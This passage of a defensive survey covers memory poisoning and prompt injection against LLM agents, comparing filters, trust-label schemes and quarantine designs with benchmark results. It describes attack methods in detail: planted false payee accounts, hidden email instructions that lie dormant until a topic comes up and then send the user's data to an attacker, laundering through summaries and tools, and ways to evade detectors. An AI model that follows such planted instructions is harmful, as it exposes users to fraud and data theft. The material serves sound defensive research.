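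Recall in this table is the share of attacks the filter flagged, out of 263 direct injections and 250 indirect ones. False alarms were measured on 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks.

| Filter | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
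| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

False alarms matter as well as recall when choosing among these filters. ProtectAI's detector and LLM Guard found about two thirds of the indirect injections, but they also flagged 43% of the harmless sentences, so an assistant using either one would fail to save many ordinary notes about security. On everyday text, they raised false alarms about 4% of the time, while the other filters almost never did.

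Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better as a judge on its own than as the last stage of Aegis, with the same rate of false alarms. Stages 1–3 reached 62% only because 155 of the indirect attacks contained strings that looked like credentials, which the search for secrets detected. The rules for injected commands found none of the indirect attacks.

### Plain false statements

The main experiment in *Utility Under Attack* used statements that were merely false. A language model received 120 questions from LongMemEval with their correct answers. For each question, it invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges between the user and the assistant that stated the false answer and reused key words from the question. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in the false exchange the assistant says 15. The 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the store.

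The Aegis filter rejected none of them. With no other defence, the agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so it retained 35% of its utility. A false exchange ranked first for every question, and false exchanges made up 20% of what the search returned. Each search returned 15 entries, so all three false exchanges must have been among them nearly every time. The entries carried the label "untrusted", but the search in this run did not use it, and using the label in ranking also causes problems.

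The paper calls this the weakest attack of its kind that its author could construct, since nobody tuned the text to the search or the filter. But the attacker had the large advantage of knowing the questions. Questions about somebody's playlists would be hard to predict, but anyone can guess that an assistant that pays invoices will look up a supplier's account number.

A better filter of the same type would not have helped, because the exchange about 15 playlists differs from a true one only in the number. Rejecting it would require the user's actual playlist count, and a system that already had that count would not need the memory. The experiment tested only the Aegis filter on these statements, but the same argument applies to any filter that has just the text as input.

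Models also filter content themselves when they decide what to save. Motwani planted false details and instructions, worded either bluntly ("Ignore the earlier setting") or plainly ("is now"), and also supplied genuine payout accounts in outside documents. The table shows how many of these the models saved.

| Model | Blunt planted items (of 58) | Plain planted items (of 50) | Genuine payout accounts (of 8) |
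|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 33 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

All the models except Llama were good at leaving out blunt text but much worse at leaving out plain text. GPT-6 Luna saved 37 of the 50 plain planted items but none of the genuine accounts, so Birch would not have been paid. Eight accounts is a small sample, and the planted items also included contact details and standing instructions, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Adding a keyword filter did not change any model's results, because the models saved memories in their own wording.

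### Trust scores and where to set the threshold

Some defences combine several checks into one trust score and save only entries above a threshold. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, did this for an agent that answers questions about medical records. Their attack tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, whether its answer is correct, and whether the text contains known attack phrases.

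With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidate entries that reached this stage scored 0.4 or less, and the system rejected them all, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 of 151 candidates and saved the other 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Fifty-four of the saved entries were malicious.

Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed the Gemini run. No entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have let in the same 82. These entries got in even though the system could check answers against the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed agent cannot do.

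Louck ran into the same difficulty with a language model that scored memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. Over 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, no threshold gave both safety and usefulness:

| Block at a score of | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 3.7% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Legitimate actions allowed | 0% | 33.3% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |

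These attacks had passed through the agent's own summaries or trusted tools, or had several planted sources supporting them, so they looked as harmless as legitimate entries.

### Comparing a memory with others in the store

A filter can do more if it also has access to what is already in the store. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a consistency check that compares each new entry with trusted ones. It uses three signals: how much the wording overlaps, whether the entries differ in their addresses or similar identifiers, and whether the new entry contains words such as "replace" or "switch".

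risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

The check rejects an entry if its risk exceeds 0.58. When s and u are both 1, they add 0.55 to the risk, so an overlap of about 7% is enough for rejection. A genuine notice that Birch has switched to a new billing address would meet these conditions as easily as a fraudulent one.

The 1,227 test cases are of three types. In 353, the attack is a single harmful entry. In 253, the attack is spread over several entries that each seem plausible alone, for example that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that its address is deploy.attacker.com. In the remaining 621, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. One such entry tells the agent to copy the month-end report to an outside address.

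The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models. The combined defence adds a check for unusual entries and gives less weight to less reliable sources.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
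| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Both write filters did worst at stopping attacks that were harmful only in combination or only later, because they check each entry when it arrives, before it is combined with others. They still more than halved the success rate of such attacks, perhaps partly because some fragments are suspicious by themselves, such as an entry that contains the attacker's address.

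The harmless entries went into the store without passing through the consistency check, so the experiment doesn't show how many genuine updates the check would refuse. As a control, Gao and colleagues tested a system that rejects every update. It correctly answered only 2.2% of the questions whose answers depended on a genuine update.

*A-MemGuard* compares memories later, when the agent is about to use one. It retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning that follows from each, and flags any memory whose reasoning conflicts with the rest. It also saves past mistakes as lessons for the agent to consult before acting. The paper reports that this cut attack success by over 95% with little loss of utility.

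Li and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested A-MemGuard on MPBench. It reduced attack success by 18% to 55%, depending on the model. It also lowered accuracy on LoCoMo for all four models, from 50.4% to 19.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Li and colleagues have a competing defence, and they tested different attacks from those *A-MemGuard* reports on, so the defence's true effectiveness may lie between the two sets of results.

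A more basic weakness is that the method works only if true memories outnumber false ones. The store holds one true entry for Birch's account. If the attacker puts the false number on three websites and the assistant saves it from each, the true entry becomes the outlier.

### Using the record to detect coordinated attacks

Planting many copies leaves traces in the source records. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks the entries a search returns for these traces before any model reads the content. It measures the share of pairs written close together in time, the repetition of writers (1 minus the ratio of different writers to entries), and the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session.

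In the worked example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The search returns four entries, three of which falsely support "yes". One writer produced those three within four seconds in one session. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time (0.5), there are two writers for four entries (0.5), and three of the four entries share a session (0.75). A formula combines these values into a score of 0.91. This exceeds the 0.78 threshold, so the system flags the results without calling a language model.

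Across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, this check caught 99% of attacks on average, compared with 38% for a language model that judged each entry separately. The full system, which uses both methods, raised false alarms in 9.6% of harmless cases. Attackers who know about the check can evade detection more often. The system caught 73% of attacks that used different writers and 47% of those that evaded all three measures. It isn't designed to detect a single planted entry.

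The check seems better suited to a store with many writers than to one person's assistant. If the user dictates four suppliers' accounts in one sitting, a search that returns them scores 1, 0.75 and 1 on the three measures, each higher than the score for the attack in the example. A personal assistant would need a different threshold, and perhaps different measures.

### What screening is still good for

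Screening remains useful against crude attacks, and parts of it are fast enough to run on everything the agent saves. The first three stages of Aegis take tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the trained detectors. These three stages also keep passwords out of the store, which is useful even when no one is attacking. While loading LongMemEval, the Aegis filter refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they seemed to contain credentials, and none of those came from a session that held an answer.

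A filter can also help set the label. If an entry from a trusted tool contains a command addressed to the model, the software can lower the entry's tier and keep it for inspection. But passing the filter should never raise an entry's tier, because all 360 false exchanges passed.

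## Keeping the label through summaries, merges and tool outputs

An agent usually summarizes its saved memories, merges them with other notes or passes their contents to tools, and each time the software must decide which label the new text gets. The false account number ending in 907 entered the store with the correct label, "untrusted". If one of these steps drops that label, checks that rely on labels will no longer stop a payment to the attacker.

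### Three ways to lose a label

Provenance laundering means that content from an untrusted source loses its label because the agent rewrites it, a tool repeats it, or several copies seem to confirm it. Louck describes all three forms, and the false account number for Birch could lose its label in any of these ways.

At the end of the month, the assistant might condense its notes on suppliers into one entry: "Pay Birch Freight at the account ending in 907." The software records the agent as the author. The entry no longer mentions the web page and reads like the firm's established practice.

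The assistant might also pass the number to the firm's accounting program to prepare a draft payment. The program returns a draft with 907 in the payee field. If the software trusts everything from that program, it will now treat the number as coming from a trusted source, although the program only repeated what it received.

Or the attacker might plant several copies. Each would still have the right label, but together they would outvote the single email from Birch in a system that looks for agreement, such as *A-MemGuard*.

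*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on summaries. In its example, a web page contains the advice to "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The model that writes the memory turns this into a "user workflow memory" to resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup. A filter would find nothing suspicious in the new sentence. The harm comes from the word "user", which makes a stranger's advice look like the user's own habit.

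### How often summaries lose the source

To measure this, Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user makes a claim, for example that their home city is Asterhaven. In the other, the same claim comes only from another source, such as a third-party report in a tool result. Seven models wrote memories of these conversations, each under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from memory products such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

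In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims that the user had never made were saved as plain facts about the user. The other combination avoided this only by saving none of these claims. Overall, the models left out 74% of these claims, saved 18% without their source and saved 8% with it, so they lost the source of about two-thirds of those they saved.

When the researchers marked the claim and required the model to save it, the source disappeared in 56% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim and how certain it was reduced this to 10%. The rate varied from under 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30% for GPT-5.4 mini. A builder should therefore include such an instruction but cannot rely on it.

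Losing the source changed what agents did later. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a memory containing the claim without its source, and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had. They could not tell the two kinds of case apart because the memory had the same text in both.

Summaries can also remove signs of doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted ten hedged remarks, such as one saying that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. The memory products Mem0 and LangMem both rewrote all ten as definite facts. Kwon then tested how the wording affects an agent that controls access to a system. Alice has only a viewer's rights, and the table shows how often five models granted her requests that exceeded them.

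| Wording of the memory | Unauthorized grants, range over five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a forged "system of record" | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% figure reflects the mix of requests, so it doesn't measure how the models differ. How certain the wording sounded mattered much more than the source named in the text. A forged source worked as well as no source, which is another reason to keep labels outside the text.

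Preserving hedges mainly prevents honest mistakes, because an attacker can write a confident sentence. In another of Kwon's tests, which involved no attacker, Alice had been an administrator, but somebody revoked her rights in a session that the agent never saw. Both products kept the promotion in memory with no sign that it might be out of date, and the agent granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none.

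### Applying the lowest-trust rule

The main defence against laundering is the rule from the integrity lattice, that a derived entry takes the lowest trust of its inputs. Xu and colleagues apply it to each claim in a memory separately:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

Here q is one claim, such as an account number, each o is an observation that supports it, and auth is the level of authority. The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Suppose the assistant writes a summary saying that Alder's account ends in 318 and Birch's in 907. A rule that labels whole entries would make both numbers untrusted. Under the rule that labels each claim, Alder's number keeps the level of the user's statement, and only Birch's drops to external.

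The same rule can cover tools. The software usually cannot observe what happens inside a tool, so Louck applies the rule at the call. The output gets the trust level of the least trusted input the agent passed in, and it counts as trusted only if the tool is also on a list of authoritative sources. The accounting program's draft stays untrusted because the agent supplied the number 907.

If tool outputs strictly inherit the labels of their inputs, checking a number becomes awkward. Suppose the assistant asks the bank whether the account ending in 552 belongs to Birch. The bank's answer becomes untrusted because the question contains a number from an email. The assistant would have to ask for Birch's account by name and compare the result with the number in the email.

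The rule also doesn't account for what happened before the call. If a colleague copied 907 from the fraudulent page into the accounting program last week, the program will return it even when the request is clean. Xu and colleagues want a tool that reads outside data to pass on that data's low trust level, but the tool can do this only if it has recorded that level.

### What it costs to lower too much

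The rule needs a list of inputs, and the easiest option is to list everything the model had in its context. A single web page then lowers the trust level of the whole session.

Zhan and colleagues tested an extreme version in which every memory got the least permissive label of any source in the conversation, and the models saw that label when they chose an action. Unauthorized actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but task success also fell, from 49.4% to 5.1%. Because each conversation contained tool results, the user's own statements got the same label as all the other content, and the models declined nearly everything. This is evidence against labelling by conversation, but it is little evidence for or against giving a claim the lowest trust level among the sources that support it.

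The researchers also tried more precise labels. One model wrote the memories, a second identified the message that best supported each one, and ordinary code assigned a label based on that message's author. In a complete run from conversation to action, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while task success stayed at about 40%. The first model left out the needed fact in 94 of the 350 authorized cases, and even when it saved the fact, the agent completed only 55% of the tasks. The labels matched reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but 26 labels were too permissive.

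That is a good result for ordinary conversations, but nobody had written the benchmark's claims to mislead the labelling model, as an attacker would.

*MemLineage* also compares coarse and fine labels on 13 legitimate actions whose context held both trusted and untrusted material. A rule that distrusts the whole context allowed none of them. Checking the source of each parameter, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed 9 and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The cases were scripted, so the numbers mainly illustrate the mechanism.

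Merging can do the same damage to a single fact. In one of Motwani's conditions, the software merged entries on the same topic even if their trust levels differed, and gave the result the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date. So when a user's statement was merged with a planted note, it became untrusted and eventually expired. Under attack, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lacked a needed detail in 12% of requests in this condition, compared with 2% when the software kept trust levels apart and enforced its other rules. Even with no attacker, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied.

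An attacker could exploit this to stop the firm from paying Alder. If the assistant merges the claim that the account ends in 907 with the user's own entry, that entry is no longer trusted, even if nobody believes the claim.

### Weighing each source's influence

A system could lower the trust of an entry only when an untrusted source had a substantial influence on it. *MemLineage* records the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote a new one, and gives each link a weight w from 0 to 1. It then sets the new entry's label as follows:

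trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new entry, p is one of its parents, and τ is a threshold. The scale runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the maximum comes from the least trusted parent whose influence exceeds τ. Suppose the assistant writes a note on delivery times after retrieving a timetable from the user and the fraudulent page. If the page's influence is 0.1 and τ is 0.3, it doesn't affect the note's label.

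The weights can come from another model that estimates influence, or from the attention values of the model that wrote the entry, which requires access to its internals. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1.

When the links between entries have weights between 0 and 1, the label can be lost as the agent repeatedly rewrites its notes. *MemLineage* illustrates this with scripted weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% with each rewrite. The label reaches the last entry only if every link's weight is above the threshold.

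| Threshold | 1 rewrite (weight 0.90) | 2 rewrites (0.63) | 3 rewrites (0.44) | 5 rewrites (0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 0.30 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 0.50 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| 0.90 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A builder who tested a threshold of 0.30 on single summaries would conclude that it works, but it would fail after five rewrites. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so the false account number would go from external to fully trusted in a single step.

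An attacker can aim for the same result. At a threshold of 0.3, an untrusted parent with a weight of 0.2 did not affect the label, and an agent that did not record the parent at all produced a trusted entry. *MemLineage* offers stricter settings, under which any link with a positive weight counts and the software blocks sensitive actions that rest on entries without parents. These settings stopped the attacks in scripted tests, but the rule about entries without parents also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

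In the main tests, *MemLineage* stopped all three types of attack, including one in which the agent's own summary hid the source of the text. Checking only who had signed each entry stopped just one type, because the agent had validly signed its own summary. With the live model GPT-5.3-codex, the planted memory led to the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*. But these tests gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1, so they support recording all the parents but provide little evidence about whether weighting them is safe.

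### Permission to act from the original source

Louck's defence is called TMA-NM, short for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. "Non-malleable" means that rewriting, repeating or copying an entry cannot expand what it is allowed to do. The defence has four parts.

1. When an entry is saved, the software fixes what it may do according to the channel it arrived on.
2. Anything derived from an untrusted entry stays untrusted, including the agent's summaries and the outputs of tools that received the entry.
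3. An untrusted value can direct a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly authorizes the action.
4. The software logs every decision in a hash chain, in which each record depends on the one before, so that later changes to the log are detectable.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Birch, and it proposes the account ending in 907. The software looks for untrusted entries that support this number and finds the web page. It then looks for trusted sources that confirm the number. Copies on other websites don't count, and neither does a line on the page such as "Bank-confirmed". If the software finds fewer than two confirmations, it asks the user. An approval covers one payment of a given amount to a given account, so an attacker cannot reuse it or swap the account afterwards. The true number, 552, came by email, so it has to pass the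 same check.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and draw on different data, as the firm's own supplier register and the bank do. Louck simulated an attacker taking over trusted sources. No attack succeeded with one compromised source. With two independent ones, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third confirmation brought this back to zero. When the two sources shared an administrator, the software counted them as one and the attacks failed.

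Kwon's results also suggest that a second source helps. When the access agent could consult a reliable directory as well as its false memory, all three models tested made every decision correctly. The directory was correct by design, so the result does not show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

#### The three theorems

Louck proved three theorems with a model checker, a program that goes through every state that a simplified system can reach.

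- A check that relies on a memory's text, or on a record of derivation that rewriting can break, can let an attack through. The checker found one in three steps: save untrusted content, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the software doesn't fix the source when it saves an entry, an attack can succeed.
- If the software does fix the source, and allows exceptions only for two independent confirmations or a fresh authorization, no sequence of steps leads to a forbidden action.

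The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirmations. The third theorem covers all 3,270 states that this system can reach. The checker also confirmed that no single step leads out of the set of safe states, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the modelled software allows an action under the same condition that defines security. The theorem does rule out getting around the check, for example through a paraphrase, but it does not show that real software can work out which memory an account number came from.

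#### Results on eight models

Louck compared five defences on eight models. The laundering column averages the results for summaries, tools and copies. The last column shows how often, without asking anyone, the agent acted on a legitimate outside value that no trusted source had confirmed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Acted on an unconfirmed value |
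|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attacks but had no effect on laundered text. Tracking within one session had no effect because it assumes the memory store is clean. All five allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. With TMA-NM, the user had to approve legitimate actions that lacked them.

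Lineage's results depend on whether the software records the link between an entry and the web page it came from. This is why the 47% for lineage seems to contradict *MemLineage*, which stopped laundering through summaries in its own tests. In Louck's version, laundering breaks the link, and the software then treats the entry as trusted. In the main tests of *MemLineage*, the link survived because everything the agent had retrieved counted as a parent. Louck also tested, on three models, a strict version of lineage that refused to act when an entry's origin was unclear. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through tools still succeeded, and the strict version blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

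The eight models date mostly from 2025 and include Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may act on planted text less often, which would lower the figures for the other defences. The zeros for TMA-NM depend much less on the model, since ordinary software makes the decision. But the software in these tests always had the correct source label, so the zeros don't measure how often a real system would label sources correctly.

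Louck removed three parts of the defence, one at a time. Removing the source labels undid the whole defence. Without the exception for confirmed values, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer use legitimate outside information. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed, because the log only helps people check decisions afterwards.

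A further test used Mem0, which rewrites entries when it saves them. TMA-NM kept its own record of sources outside Mem0, so the rewriting could not change a label. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. This is probably the most useful result for a builder, because it shows that an existing memory product can keep summarizing as it does now while other software tracks the labels.

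#### What the defence leaves open

TMA-NM does not prevent biased answers, because untrusted entries may still appear in them. If a user asks for Birch's account number, gets 907 from an untrusted entry and types it into a payment request, the number loses its untrusted label.

The software must also match the value in an action to the memories it came from. This is fairly easy for a payment call, which has a field for the account. But in one of the supporting studies, Louck matched values by their text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the account number. Text matching could also miss a number that the agent assembled from fragments in several entries. Louck proposes attaching the label to each value as it moves through the system, but leaves this to future work.

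### Labels for each claim

PPMF (Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall), the defence by Xu and colleagues, resembles TMA-NM but labels each claim separately. When the agent proposes an action, PPMF looks for the memories that support each argument of the action, such as a recipient or a file. It uses explicit references to memories if there are any, and otherwise compares accounts, addresses and similar details. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them, so a confirmed memory about Alder cannot raise the trust given to the false number for Birch. As in TMA-NM, the decision depends only on records kept by the software.

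When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter reduced this to 20% for the basic attacks but made no difference to attacks with more indirect wording. PPMF blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and still allowed actions that the user had confirmed. A version that checked actions without source records also stopped the attacks, but only by rejecting legitimate actions as well.

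Like Louck's tests, these results assume that the source records are intact. The models that wrote the memories were also fairly small and old, but all of them showed the problem on tasks derived from AgentDojo. Each rewrote at least 96% of the planted content so that it seemed to come from the user's history or to have the user's support, even when few of the attacks succeeded.

### Rules for merging memories

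The following rules draw on these results. The third goes beyond what the experiments tested, but the Birch example shows why it is needed.

1. Keep the original entries, and have each merged entry list all its parents. If a label turns out to be wrong, the software can then correct everything that depends on it.
2. Do not merge trusted entries with untrusted ones. Alder's account from the user and the false one from the web page should remain two entries.
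3. Do not settle a conflict between untrusted entries by keeping the newest. Both entries for Birch are untrusted, so the second rule would allow a merge, and the attacker's newer number would replace the true one. Keep both, with their sources and dates.
4. When a summary draws on several sources, label each claim by the sources behind it. If the software can't tell which sources those are, give the claim the lowest trust of anything in the model's context.
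5. Give a merged entry the document identifiers of all its parents and the earliest of their expiry dates.
6. Treat an entry with no recorded parents as untrusted unless it came directly through a trusted channel.
7. Label a tool's output by what the agent passed in as well as by the tool. To confirm a number, ask for it by the supplier's name and leave the untrusted number out of the request.
8. When the user confirms a value, save the confirmation as a new entry from the user and leave the old label alone. Never raise trust because several untrusted entries agree.
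9. Preserve doubts and dates in the wording. "A web page gave 907 as Birch's new account on 2 April" is a better summary than "Birch's account ends in 907", even though the software must not rely on that wording for its label.

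## Keeping web content apart from trusted memory

A correct label limits the actions a memory entry can trigger, but the model still reads the entry's text. That text can bias an answer or a plan even if the software later refuses an action such as a payment. Quarantine keeps untrusted content where the model that plans and acts cannot read it directly.

There are also simpler ways to separate web content from trusted memory. The table runs from the bluntest to the finest.

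| Option | What it stops | What it loses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing once a session has read outside content | Planted text entering the store | Everything useful from the rest of the session, including Birch's real account | The assistant asks for details it has already seen |
| Save it with an expiry date | Attacks that wait longer than the limit | Genuine facts needed after the limit | An attack succeeds early, or a needed detail is missing later |
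| Keep it in a separate store, searched only on request | Planted text turning up in unrelated conversations | Facts the assistant would have brought up unasked | Planted text has its full effect in a session that searches for it |
| Have a reader without tools extract typed fields | Instructions, which don't fit the fields | Anything the fields have no room for | A well-formed field holds a wrong value |
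| Pass values by handle | Untrusted text reaching the planning model | Tasks whose next step depends on the text | The right action uses a wrong value, or the task stalls |

### An attack that waits for a topic

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these options and three other defences on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email with hidden instructions, for example to forward any message in which the user discusses tax. When the assistant reads the email, the instructions get into its memory. They have no effect until a later session, when the user mentions their income while asking about a tax return and the assistant emails that message to the attacker. The other trigger topics are finance, health, legal matters and identity documents.

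The researchers adapted the attacks to each defence. For every combination of topic, memory system and defence, a language model rewrote the email in rounds of eight variants until one worked perfectly on a training case or 40 rounds had passed. The researchers then tried the best variant three times on each of four new cases, which makes 60 runs per figure across the five topics. Every published rate is a multiple of 5%, so the three tries at each case seem to have nearly always agreed, and 60 runs may be little more informative than 20.

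The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when 100 harmless sessions separate the hostile email from the trigger. Each cell lists average utility, the harmonic mean of utility, and attack success, all as percentages.

| Defence | List loaded every time | Mem0 | Search over past text | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 / 72 / 85 | 94 / 93 / 80 | 99 / 99 / 85 | 86 / 0 / 100 |
| Save only the user's messages | Not applicable | 76 / 50 / 10 | 89 / 70 / 5 | 75 / 0 / 5 |
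| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 54 / 0 / 0 | 66 / 0 / 5 | 71 / 0 / 5 | 57 / 0 / 0 |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 59 / 48 / 85 | 79 / 64 / 20 | 89 / 88 / 30 | Not applicable |
| Block sending after untrusted content | 51 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 | 71 / 0 / 0 | 57 / 0 / 0 |

Utility here covers seven kinds of task without an attack, such as recalling something the user said or answering an email with facts from an earlier session. The harmonic mean is

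7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

where each u is the success rate on one kind of task. It falls to zero if the assistant fails completely at any one of them, which an ordinary average can hide.

With GPT-5-mini and no defence, attacks succeeded in 15% to 85% of runs, depending on the memory system. Nearly every defence reduced the success rate to zero.

### Saving less, or saving it elsewhere

Saving nothing after the assistant has read the inbox is simple and worked well against the attack. Success dropped to zero on two kinds of task, both of which needed a memory from a session in which the assistant had read email. The other five kinds hardly changed, and with search over past text the average was 71%, almost exactly five sevenths. A user who never needs the assistant to remember anything from an email would lose little, but the firm that pays Birch would have to supply its account number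 again each time.

Saving only the user's messages is a less restrictive defence, because the assistant still remembers what the user says while they go through email together. It forgets its own suggestions, though, so it can't return to a plan it proposed last week. On tasks that rely on those suggestions, Gemini's success rate with search over past text fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to zero. With Mem0, success on two other kinds of task rose by 42 percentage points, because the store held less clutter. Das and colleagues did not apply this defence to an assistant that saves memories by calling a tool, because planted text could make it call the tool.

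Both defences should have kept the planted text out of memory completely, yet a few attacks still succeeded. Gemini also leaked data in 5% of runs when it had no memory store, so some of the remaining leaks may not have come from memory. For instance, the assistant may have opened the hostile email again.

The software has to set an expiry date, because the planted instructions did not fade by themselves. Attack success was high straight after the email and still high 100 sessions later. The expiry period should start when the agent reads the page and should not restart when the agent uses the entry. Lin and colleagues point out that a store that keeps the most frequently or recently used entries may preserve hostile ones and discard genuine ones. Expiry doesn't help if the trigger is a common topic, since the user will probably mention it before the entry expires.

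With a separate store for outside content, the software searches trusted memory automatically and outside content only when the user asks, for example, "What did that page say about delivery times?" The instruction about tax would then stay out of the context when the user brings up a tax return. It would still enter the context if the user asked what an old email said about tax, so a builder needs a rule for what the assistant may do after such a search.

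The last defence in the table marks a session, and everything saved in it, as untrusted once the assistant has read the inbox. A later session that retrieves a marked entry also becomes untrusted, and the software blocks all further sending in untrusted sessions. This stopped every attack, but it also prevented the assistant from reading an email and replying to it in the same session. Das and colleagues did not combine the rule with a separate store. Doing so should restrict the assistant less, because sessions that used only trusted memory could still send messages.

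They proved that the rule prevents this attack, but the proof holds only if the software marks every session it should. When another group ran the published code with the model GLM-5, two attacks in twenty succeeded with each of two memory systems. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced the successes to the function for searching email, which marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program while the function for sending email checked a different part. The logs show that the block failed, but not that the planted memories caused the leaks. An audit should therefore check that every tool that reads outside content updates the same record that the sending tools check.

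### A reader without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the two variable names, not the text of the email or the summary.

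Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He called his solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and a single mistake can leak untrusted text to the privileged model. It also assumes that the user doesn't paste in hostile text.

The design had another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind described two years later. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out a sensible plan but sends the document to the wrong person. The same thing would happen with Birch's account. No instruction reaches the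 model that makes the payment, but the handle it uses contains the number ending in 907, so the money would go to the wrong account.

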